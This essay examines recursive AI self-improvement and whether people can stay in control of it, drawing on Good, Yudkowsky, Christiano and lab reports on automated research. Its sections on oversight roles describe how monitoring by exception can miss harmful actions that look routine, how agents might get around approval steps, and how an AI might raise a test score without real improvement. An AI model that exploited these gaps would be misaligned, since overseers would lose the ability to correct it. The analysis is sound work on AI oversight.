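# Whether early AI self-improvement would stay under human supervision

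## Recursive self-improvement and the work of building an AI model

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which is then better at building its successor. For most of the sixty years since the idea appeared, it was a thought experiment, because no machine could do a useful part of an AI researcher's job. The companies with the most capable models now give those models most of their programming and a growing share of their research. People still direct and check the work and approve the results, but how long they can keep doing so depends partly on what the work involves.

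### Good's argument

The original argument about recursive self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected such machines to design all later ones, on principles he declined to guess at.

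"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument doesn't establish how hard the next improvement would be. If each generation of machines is 10% better at design than the last, but the next improvement is 20% harder to find, progress slows down even though no human is involved. Decades later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the problem as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses the intelligence it has to get more.

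Good's argument also starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. It doesn't cover the earlier period, when machines do some of the research and people do the rest, and the question of supervision arises in that period.

### Getting better, and getting better at improving

A system can improve many times without getting better at improving. A chess program that adjusts itself over a million games against its own copies becomes strong at chess but no better at designing chess programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with building this distinction into the definition, under the name "seed AI": the self-improvement has to expand the system's capacity to improve, not just raise its scores on tasks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns the distinction into a test of whether a change that the system keeps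 alters how the next improvement comes about.

The definition of recursive self-improvement that is easiest to apply to real systems is based on how much work each improvement takes. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Sunehag (2026) requires that a system help build a successor that needs less work than its predecessor did to achieve the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. These gains must continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

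One recent experiment shows how demanding that standard is. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a small improvement loop they built at the company Weco AI. The loop was designed to improve a research agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to write, run and revise code. A second agent read the research agent's code and proposed a rewrite. The rewritten version then worked through a fixed set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget, and the loop kept it only if its results on hidden data beat the best version so far. Over eight days, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

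The researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in one sense it is, since each accepted version became the starting point for the next edit. But the human-engineered agent wrote all of these edits, so the improver never changed. When the researchers used an improved agent as the editor, it kept producing accepted changes, but the runs were too noisy, and too expensive to repeat, to show whether it edited better than the human-engineered agent. The result is therefore still open by Sunehag's standard.

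Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of the published research. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Published research is an incomplete guide, though, because the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to disclose.

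### One turn of the loop

An improvement loop is the repeated cycle of choosing, making, testing and adopting a change to an AI system. A loop might start when a company that trains large language models (the AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) finds that its current model loses track of the task in long programming jobs.

Someone first has to decide to work on this weakness before the others and guess its cause. They might guess that the model saw too few long jobs in training. Checking this on a full-size model would cost far too much, so the team designs an experiment with two small models that differ only in the share of long jobs in their training data. A careful team also decides in advance which test it will use to compare them and how big a difference would count.

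Next, the team (or, these days, its AI agents) collects the extra training jobs, alters the training code and writes the test. The experiment runs on a cluster of specialised chips, perhaps for days. A person or an agent has to watch the runs, because some crash and others go wrong without crashing.

The evaluator is whatever is used to judge whether a proposed change is an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in a different survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, include test suites, proof checkers, AI judges and human raters. In the example, the evaluator is a programming test. Judging the result is hard because a higher score might reflect luck or a quirk of the test that the model has learned to exploit, and a real gain in a small model can vanish in a large one. Someone still has to decide how far to trust the score.

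If the team believes the number, it adds the change to the company's shared code and training recipe, alongside changes from other teams. Eventually the company trains its next model with all the accepted changes, while engineers watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour. Researchers then start using the new model to write their code and run their experiments. This last step can make the loop recursive, because a model that makes the next round of research cheaper or better improves the process that produced it.

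Companies divide this work in roughly the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, sorts the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The research group Epoch AI created this scheme because the standard database of occupations describes AI research too vaguely to track its automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, working out what to try next).

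Recursive self-improvement does not require a new model at each step. Srikanth and colleagues changed only the code around the underlying language models, which is why seven improvements could fit into eight days. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists other routes besides better code and designs: AI can produce better training data, and groups of AI agents can divide up work more effectively. A developer that watched only for new models would miss much of this improvement.

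### Labour, computing power and data

Labour is one of three inputs to the self-improvement loop. It used to mean researchers and engineers, but now includes AI agents, which a company can add by the thousand if it has the chips to run them. This transfer of research and engineering work from people to AI systems is called AI R&D automation.

The company needs computing power, or "compute", to run experiments, train the next model, run the agents that do the research and serve customers. These uses compete, so running more agents leaves less compute for everything else, and a thousand agents with good ideas still have to wait for chips to test them on. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

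Data means the text and code that models learn from and, increasingly, practice tasks with a built-in way of scoring attempts. AI now helps make all of these. Sunehag cites GitHub, the largest host of shared software, which recorded 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code ends up in the training data of later models. People help determine which code survives long enough to be included by directing, testing and reviewing the work, so human judgement enters the loop through the data as well as through the decisions of the company's staff. This contribution is easy to overlook and will probably be slow to disappear.

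### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which each round of improvement makes the next one faster. A takeoff can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, if the rounds of improvement don't keep getting faster.

Suppose the first round takes six months. If every later round also takes six months, AI may still end up far beyond human ability, but there is no explosion, and people have the same amount of time to examine the twentieth system as they had for the first. Now suppose each round takes 80% as long as the one before. The eighth round then takes less than six weeks, and the total time for any number of rounds, however large, never exceeds

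$$\frac{6}{1-0.8} = 30 \text{ months.}$$

Real rounds would hit physical limits long before that sum was complete, because making chips and running experiments take time. If each round instead takes 10% longer than the last, the models keep improving but the process gradually slows.

The length of a round is roughly $T = W/R$, where $W$ is the work that the next improvement needs and $R$ is the rate at which the company can get work done. Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires $W$ to fall for comparable improvements. But the speed of progress depends on $T$, which can fall even while $W$ rises. If the next improvement needs 50% more work and the company has doubled its rate of work by adding agents and chips, the round takes 25% less time. Sunehag similarly notes that machine computation per improvement can go up while human effort per improvement goes down, and that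 progress then speeds up if human effort was the limit.

Human supervision depends partly on how much time people have to check each AI system before the next one arrives. The AI industry could shorten that time even if it didn't meet the strict test for recursive self-improvement.

### Whose "self"?

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a single program rewriting its own code. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "hard" version, in which an AI modifies itself and keeps its memories and goals. In the "easy" version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. The large developers are working towards something much closer to the easy version. *From AGI to ASI* says in a footnote that it uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself.

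The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks the term "self-improvement" hides too much. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that what counts as the "self" depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. Salvaggio quotes Chen and colleagues, who say every improvement loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and argues that the substitute is only as good as the automated check built for a particular task. Something has to produce and revise that signal, and Salvaggio holds that today's models cannot do this equally well at every level of their own construction. A fully enclosed loop would then amplify its own output, like a microphone placed too close to its speaker.

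The point about boundaries seems right. A single model does hardly any self-improvement, since it does not choose its training data, buy its chips or decide when to train its successor. A company's whole research operation, with its staff, agents, code, data and chips, is plainly improving in a way that feeds further improvement, but this "self" includes people. The microphone comparison is a weaker objection to that larger system, which constantly takes in signals from outside, such as measured running times and user complaints. The dispute over the word therefore leads to the practical question of whether the operation could come to do without the people inside the boundary.

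### The position in late 2026

AI cannot yet do all the work of building an AI model on its own. It does write most of the code at the leading developers, including more than 80% of what Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But people still direct the research. OpenAI said in September that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In November the company still described humans as "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

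One claim about what happens next is that people will supervise early self-improvement. On this view, AI will take over the research piece by piece, and the people still needed for the remaining pieces will be able to see what is going on and stop it. OpenAI assumes something like this in its plans, since the automated researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 is meant to work under human supervision.

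The other claim is that the loop may close before anyone can react. A closed loop runs from one AI generation to the next without needing human work or approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from recent measurements puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. People inside the industry worry too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. This claim is about what could happen, so evidence that supervision is the more likely outcome does not refute it. If it is true, a company could go from AI that needs its researchers to AI that does not before a government or the company's own board could notice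 and decide what to do.

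## What counts as a human in the loop

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Most people in the industry would probably agree. But a company could claim to meet this standard whether its engineers read every line of AI-written code or its agents do everything and one executive can switch them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, sensibly recommends that anyone discussing autonomous self-improvement specify "the degree and location of human involvement".

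Strictly, a human in the loop is someone whose action or approval the improvement loop needs in order to continue. One way to check is to ask whether the loop would stop if that person went home for a month and nobody replaced them. Some people a company would count as supervisors fail this check, though they may still be useful.

### Five roles

People can be in the loop by doing some of the work, such as guessing why a model loses track of long programming jobs or rescuing a training run that has crashed. They are needed only while AI can't do that work, and once it can, they lose their hold on the loop even without any accident or misconduct. Even before then, doing part of the work may be a weak form of supervision. A technician who replaces failed chips is indispensable but may not know what the chips are being used to train. People who work on the loop are supervising it only if they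 can tell from their work what is going on and can refuse to continue.

People can approve each step, so that no change enters the code or the training recipe until someone agrees to it. If the approver does nothing, the loop stops, so supervision is unusually robust to absence and delay. Supervision is lost only if the approver starts agreeing without judging the changes, the agents find a way around the approval, or the company drops the requirement.

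Under supervision by exception, the loop continues unless something is flagged, even if the supervisor does nothing. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents works largely like this, according to figures in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. One automated system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of those, the highest-priority ones, go to a person.

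People therefore see roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be a good use of their attention if the flags and the ranking are good, but nobody will read about an agent's harmful action if it looks routine. Supervision by exception fails if the flags miss what matters, if there are more flags than people can review, or if the damage is done before anyone reads the transcript.

People can also set the goals and tests and leave the rest of the work to the AI. A team might ask for a model that does better on long programming jobs without getting worse at anything else, then check the result a week later. Their control depends on how well the test matches what they wanted. They lose it if the AI raises the score without improving the model, can change the test, or starts choosing the goals. A test written for this year's models may also be a poor measure of next year's.

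In the smallest role, humans can only stop the work. A company's board, for example, might be able to halt a training run but otherwise take no part in the research. For this to work, someone has to notice a problem and tell the board while stopping would still help. The board then has to be willing to give up the benefits of the run, and its order has to reach every copy of the system. Supervision fails if any of these steps fails, and the board may have had no practice at any of them.

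By the strict definition, people who do necessary work or approve each step are in the loop. People who step in only for exceptions, or who can only stop the loop, are outside it because it keeps running unless they intervene. People who set goals and tests are in the loop while they set them, then outside it until someone needs a new goal.

Companies mix these roles, and they may call a loop closed while people still have some of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a guide to AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. At Cherny's step 4, "the loop is fully closed" and AI starts most of the agents, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". In July, Cherny put Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". By Cherny's account, a company can still supervise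 a closed loop, but since the work continues without its approval, it has to rely on giving clear goals and on problems being flagged reliably.

The number of people involved is a poor guide to how much the loop depends on them. A company could employ a thousand researchers whose absence would barely slow the loop, or a single release manager without whom it could not release a model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for "high closure" with substantial human participation, though it uses "closure" to mean how efficiently AI's contributions feed back into research.

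### Power, understanding and time

Each of the five roles gives a person some mix of the power to approve or refuse, an understanding of what they are approving, and time to act. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

Suppose a manager has to approve every change to a company's training code. Agents submit 300 changes a day, and each would take 20 minutes to read properly, so reading them all would take 100 hours. The manager has the power to reject changes, but doesn't have time to read them all and doesn't understand this part of the code.

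An engineer who wrote the original code but has since moved to another team might see exactly what is wrong with the plan for a training run ten minutes before it starts. If the engineer has no authority over the run and can't reach anyone who does before it begins, they understand the problem but can't act on it. If the company announced the run three months in advance, members of the public would have plenty of time, but no say in the decision and little idea of what the run would produce.

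METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a real example of understanding without power. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined Anthropic from August to October using internal data and staff interviews, according to a summary by Globaia. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and warn people, but its job was to assess the company and did not include approving the next training run.

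How much a shortage of reviewers' time matters depends on whether changes go ahead by default. If each change has to wait for approval, slow reviewers create a queue. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of its code. This is inconvenient for the company but an encouraging sign for supervision, because a queue forms only where changes have to wait. Under supervision by exception, where work continues unless a reviewer steps in, slow reviewers don't hold up the research, and they find out later what they missed.

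The power to refuse is probably the most valuable of the three, because a person who has it can often obtain the others. An approver who says "not until I've read it" gains time, and may use that time to understand the work, though this slows the company down. Someone with only understanding or only time cannot obtain the others this way. But a manager who is punished for every delay has less power than the job description suggests, and some work may be too complicated to understand no matter how long the approver spends reading.

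### Epoch AI's scale

The most widely used measure of how much AI research people still do comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Denain, Kwon and Ho divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. They describe the ratings as quite subjective.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
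| 1, Marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing | The task, in the same way as before |
| 2, Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work, and reviews everything |
| 3, Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4, Leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
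| 5, Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

In September, Anthropic applied this scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was at "autonomous". So the largest share, more than 64%, was at "collaborates" (level 3), where a person still directs the work closely.

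"Leads" here means that AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while the person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". It does not mean that Claude decides what Anthropic should research. A researcher who asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow, and then accepts its fix, has let Claude lead that task, even if the researcher didn't understand the fix. The phrase "reviews everything" appears at level 2 but not at level 4, and, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition of "leads" doesn't require understanding. A task at level 4 could therefore have a careful approver, a careless one, or someone who steps in only when the work looks wrong.

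IT之家 reports that Anthropic produced the figures by drawing about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouping them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Claude was thus judging how much of the work Claude does, and it could have erred in either direction. Written records probably also under-represent decisions that people make in conversation, which would tend to make the human share look too small. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be entirely an artefact of the method, but the exact number is too uncertain to rely on.

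METR's findings are consistent with nothing being at level 5 yet. According to Globaia's summary, most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI helping researchers, and AI working alone does not yet contribute anything major to the most important parts of model training.

The main weakness of using such a percentage to judge supervision is that it doesn't show which tasks people do. Suppose AI does 99% of a company's research tasks autonomously, and the other 1% is the decision to start training each new model. If a well-informed person makes that decision, the loop still depends on human approval. At another company, people might do half the tasks but have much less control because all of those tasks are clerical.

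A task can also disappear without AI taking it over. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which may be unnecessary if AI systems can share results with each other in other ways. Dropping the memo would save effort and look harmless in the statistics, but the human supervisor may have been relying on reading it.

### The five-level roadmap

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that 35 Chinese researchers posted on 10 September 2026, uses a different scale, based on which decisions an AI system makes about its own improvement. Some of the researchers work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1, the system carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.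 At Level 3, it also decides what to learn next, and at Level 4, it decides how to adapt after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Anthropic reports nothing at the top of Epoch AI's scale, but that scale measures something different. A small experimental program that rewrites its own method of improvement could count as Level 5 on the roadmap even if a person watches every run. An agent that restarts crashed training jobs all night could be at level 5 on Epoch AI's scale without redesigning anything.

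The roadmap's Level 5 also leaves people able to set objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases. The headline of CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) ends with "without human intervention", which a reader could easily take to rule out these controls. A claim that a system has "reached Level 5" therefore reveals little about whether it is under supervision. It would be more useful to know which of the four controls people kept and whether anyone had used them.

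### "Explicit human approval and assistance"

Some scientists have proposed a minimum level of human involvement. In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a consensus statement that no AI "should be able to" copy or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".

The word "explicit" rules out supervision by exception and the mere power to stop, because a person who hasn't objected has not explicitly approved anything. Approving each step would satisfy the first half of the phrase, but "assistance" means that people must also contribute to the improvement. Doing part of the work clearly counts as assistance, and setting the goal and writing the test might count on a generous reading. Read literally, then, the statement requires people to approve each improvement and also to help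 make it, and none of the five roles is certain to meet both requirements.

If the rule requires people both to assist an automated researcher and to approve its changes, a researcher that did all the work itself would break the rule even if it submitted every change to a careful, well-informed person. One could argue that this is the right result, because a system that needs human help is harder to lose control of than one that only asks permission. But AI will need less help as it improves, and a company would then have to hold back work that its agents could do just to keep them dependent on people. The approval requirement is more durable, because people can still approve changes after AI stops needing their help.

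It also matters how much each approval covers. In the Weco AI experiment, an automated test chose the seven rewrites that the loop kept. This broke the rule seven times if every change needs approval, but not if the rule applies to the whole project, which the researchers approved when they started the loop. A company could use the same reasoning to sign off once on each new model, or once on a year-long research programme, even though the rule includes the word "explicit".

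The phrase "should be able to" also makes the statement stricter. A company's policy might require every change to go to a reviewer, while its agents had the technical access to make changes on their own. Even if everyone followed the policy, the system would still be able to improve itself without approval.

### A reviewer who approves everything unread

A reviewer who must approve every change, and who approves all of them without reading any, would formally pass nearly every test. The loop stops if the reviewer is absent. The reviewer's work fits Epoch AI's description of a task that AI leads, since someone approves the output, and it meets the approval half of the IDAIS demand.

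Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". They are right that this does not check individual changes, because the reviewer approves harmful and harmless ones alike. But a reviewer who in practice reviews nothing can still stop the loop. If a colleague reports that last night's agents behaved strangely, the reviewer can stop approving changes, and no more will go through. The reviewer is somewhat better placed to do this than a distant board, because the loop halts if the reviewer does nothing.

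When an approver can stop changes but doesn't read them, a log that names an approver for every change can mislead colleagues. They may assume that someone checked the changes and relax their own checks. It would be safer to record only that the approver could stop each change, so that everyone knows the changes still have to be read elsewhere.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between this and careful reading, and accounts of current practice differ. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line, while Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits he barely looks at raw code any more.

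### An alignment project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which people had almost the opposite role, thinking hard about the project at the start and then leaving nearly all of it to AI. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

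The scoring used two reference points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's result was the share of that gap it recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score achieved} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. In total, they spent 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. The efforts weren't equal, since two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours. But the agents cost only about $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford to give them ten times as many hours as the researchers had.

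People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role. By the strict definition, no human was in the loop while the agents ran their experiments, because they didn't need anyone's work or approval to go on to the next one. But the project was not a closed loop in AI development, because it covered only one research problem, and a method that works in an experiment doesn't become part of the next Claude until someone decides to use it.

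The agents' supervisors were in a better position than the reviewer who approves everything unread. They knew what they had asked for and how they would measure it, and they could study the results for as long as they liked before acting on them. They saw much less of the steps in between, so their oversight depended almost entirely on the score.

The agents almost closed the gap that people had told them to close, but their score did not measure how much of the gain would survive at full scale. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where the company would want to use such a method. A separate test, which wasn't part of the agents' goal, revealed this. A team that supervised only through the original score would have seen 97% and had no reason to look further.

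## The argument that a gradual start keeps people involved

One reason to expect people to supervise early self-improvement is that AI will probably start out bad at it. A developer is unlikely to go overnight from having no AI help to having AI that can run the whole improvement loop. In between there should be systems that can do some of the work and need people for the rest. As an argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

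1. AI that is poor at improving AI will exist before AI that is good at it.
2. Developers will use the poor version as soon as it saves them effort.
3. The poor version will need people in order to be useful.
4. So people will lead the first rounds of self-improvement, and those rounds will be visible.

The three premises are only about the beginning, so the claim that people will stay in control of the later rounds needs a separate argument.

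### Hanson and the toolmakers

The economist Robin Hanson defended an early version of this view in 2008, in a long series of blog posts debating Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can "take over the world". He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

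Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better computer tools. Engelbart's team built such tools, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If AI is like this, no small project will get far ahead alone, and a great many people will take part in improving AI.

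Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. A better mouse saves an engineer some time but leaves the engineer's brain as it was, whereas an AI that improves AI is working on the thing that does the thinking. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with good tools.

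Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. That is a separate question from supervision, because thousands of people can contribute to a technology without any of them being able to stop it.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

The best-known version of the argument is Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and led alignment work at OpenAI. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely valuable, so developers would have strong reasons to build and use it. Similarly, AI should be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it.

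The human brain is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but they have not built even a small part of a space programme. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. If some ingredient of general intelligence is very useful, they will put a weak version of it into their products early. Yudkowsky thinks the example shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities, whatever the designer was aiming for. Their disagreement probably depends mainly on this question about how minds work, rather than on how companies behave.

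Christiano also offered a test of who was right. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, supports the third premise by describing how AI research gets done. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes researchers directing many specialised tools, each of which makes some part of research easier. He rejects the picture of a single machine rewriting itself. For example, practitioners once worked out by hand, for every new kind of model, how training should change each adjustable number in the network. Software then automated this work, which opened the field to many more people. Better methods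 of choosing a training run's settings often make the search for them ten or more times as efficient.

In this picture people are the link between the tools, so the loop can't run without them. But Drexler also notes that "the task of coordinating tool use is itself a task". An AI could learn to do it, and he assumes that research tasks will eventually be fully automated. He expects improvements to accumulate gradually and to compound, and he thinks removing every bottleneck would amount to a revolution. He is optimistic because he thinks open systems made of many parts, which people can steer, would be as useful as a single autonomous agent and less risky. Developers would therefore have to choose to continue supervision.

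### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky's fullest reply is about thresholds. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates them with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in 1942. Whether such a reaction grows depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A burst of neutrons dies away if $k$ is below 1 and keeps growing if $k$ is above 1.

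Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would become able to sustain a chain reaction between its 56th and 57th layers. Rods coated in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction down while the team added the 57th layer. The team then pulled one rod out six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and settled. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would not settle. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the reaction down.

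At that point $k$ was only 1.0006. The level took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So an increase of roughly 0.6% in $k$ is enough to turn a reaction that people can manage by hand into one that is over before anyone can react.

Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean to argue by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. But the example does show that "a weaker version will come first" can be true and of little use. An almost critical pile became critical when the rod was pulled out another twelve inches. Yudkowsky made the same objection about self-improvement when he went through Christiano's essay in 2021, saying the mediocre version might come only a month, or an hour, before the great one.

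Crossing a threshold doesn't have to be sudden in calendar time, though. Suppose each unit of improvement leads on average to 0.99 of a further unit. One initial unit then yields 100 in total before the process dies out. At 1.01, the total has no limit, but each round is only 1% larger than the last, so it takes about 70 rounds for their size to double. Doubling takes 35 years if a round lasts six months, and ten weeks if it lasts a day. How much warning people get depends on the length of a round and on how far past the threshold the first big change takes the system.

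In a 2022 exchange, Christiano doubted that the threshold mattered at all. He thought people and AI systems working together were already getting increasing returns, and that AI's share of the work would grow from there. On this view, self-reinforcing improvement has no distinct starting point, because it has been under way for a long time with people contributing to it.

### The predictions since 2023

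Events have tested parts of these old texts and supported the first two premises. AI that was poor at AI research came first, and developers didn't wait for it to become good before using it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government and universities. The companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public. One employee described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

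Christiano was also right about the form the work would take. In 2022 he predicted that AI would help build AI by doing ordinary programming and research, in small steps and with heavy human oversight, inside large laboratories with enormous computing budgets. This fairly describes most of what Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, and no single program has rewritten itself into a superintelligence.

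Hanson's record is more mixed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with one invention leading to the next over decades or centuries. That now looks much too slow. Modern AI does draw on a vast community, through published research, shared code and the text people have written. But *Lossy self-improvement*, which argues that self-improvement is real and won't lead to a fast takeoff, describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

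The world economy has not doubled in four years, and it is growing far more slowly than the roughly 19% a year that would require. Christiano's forecast has not been proved wrong, because it concerns the order of two events and neither has occurred. But if superintelligence arrived in the next year or two and quickly remade the economy, a complete four-year doubling could not happen first. AI's development would then have been gradual inside the laboratories but would have looked sudden to almost everyone else.

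Yudkowsky's threshold remains untested, since he was writing about AI that can carry on the process by itself. The closest thing to a jump so far is this year's steep rise in the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads. Part of that rise could come from steady progress, because many tasks may have been just short of the line between "collaborates" and "leads" and crossed it at about the same time. The rise therefore gives both sides some support. The underlying ability may have grown smoothly, but the division of labour, which determines what people see and decide, changed a great deal in six months.

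### One set of facts, four forecasts

Participants at the CSET workshop agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about its meaning. Some observers see researchers' use of AI to build AI as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as another improvement in tools, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Toner and colleagues found that people talked past each other because they had different models of what automation does, and the report describes four of these models.

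| Model | Progress | People's part in research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI soon overcomes each bottleneck, and its boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to 1,000 times | Falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but the gains are too small to keep compounding, and AI levels off early | Shrinks, while AI stays limited |
| Amdahl's law | The tasks AI can't do limit the speed of the whole | Stays large, at a manageable pace |
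| Expanding pie | Possibly very fast | Stays central, because progress keeps calling for new kinds of human work |

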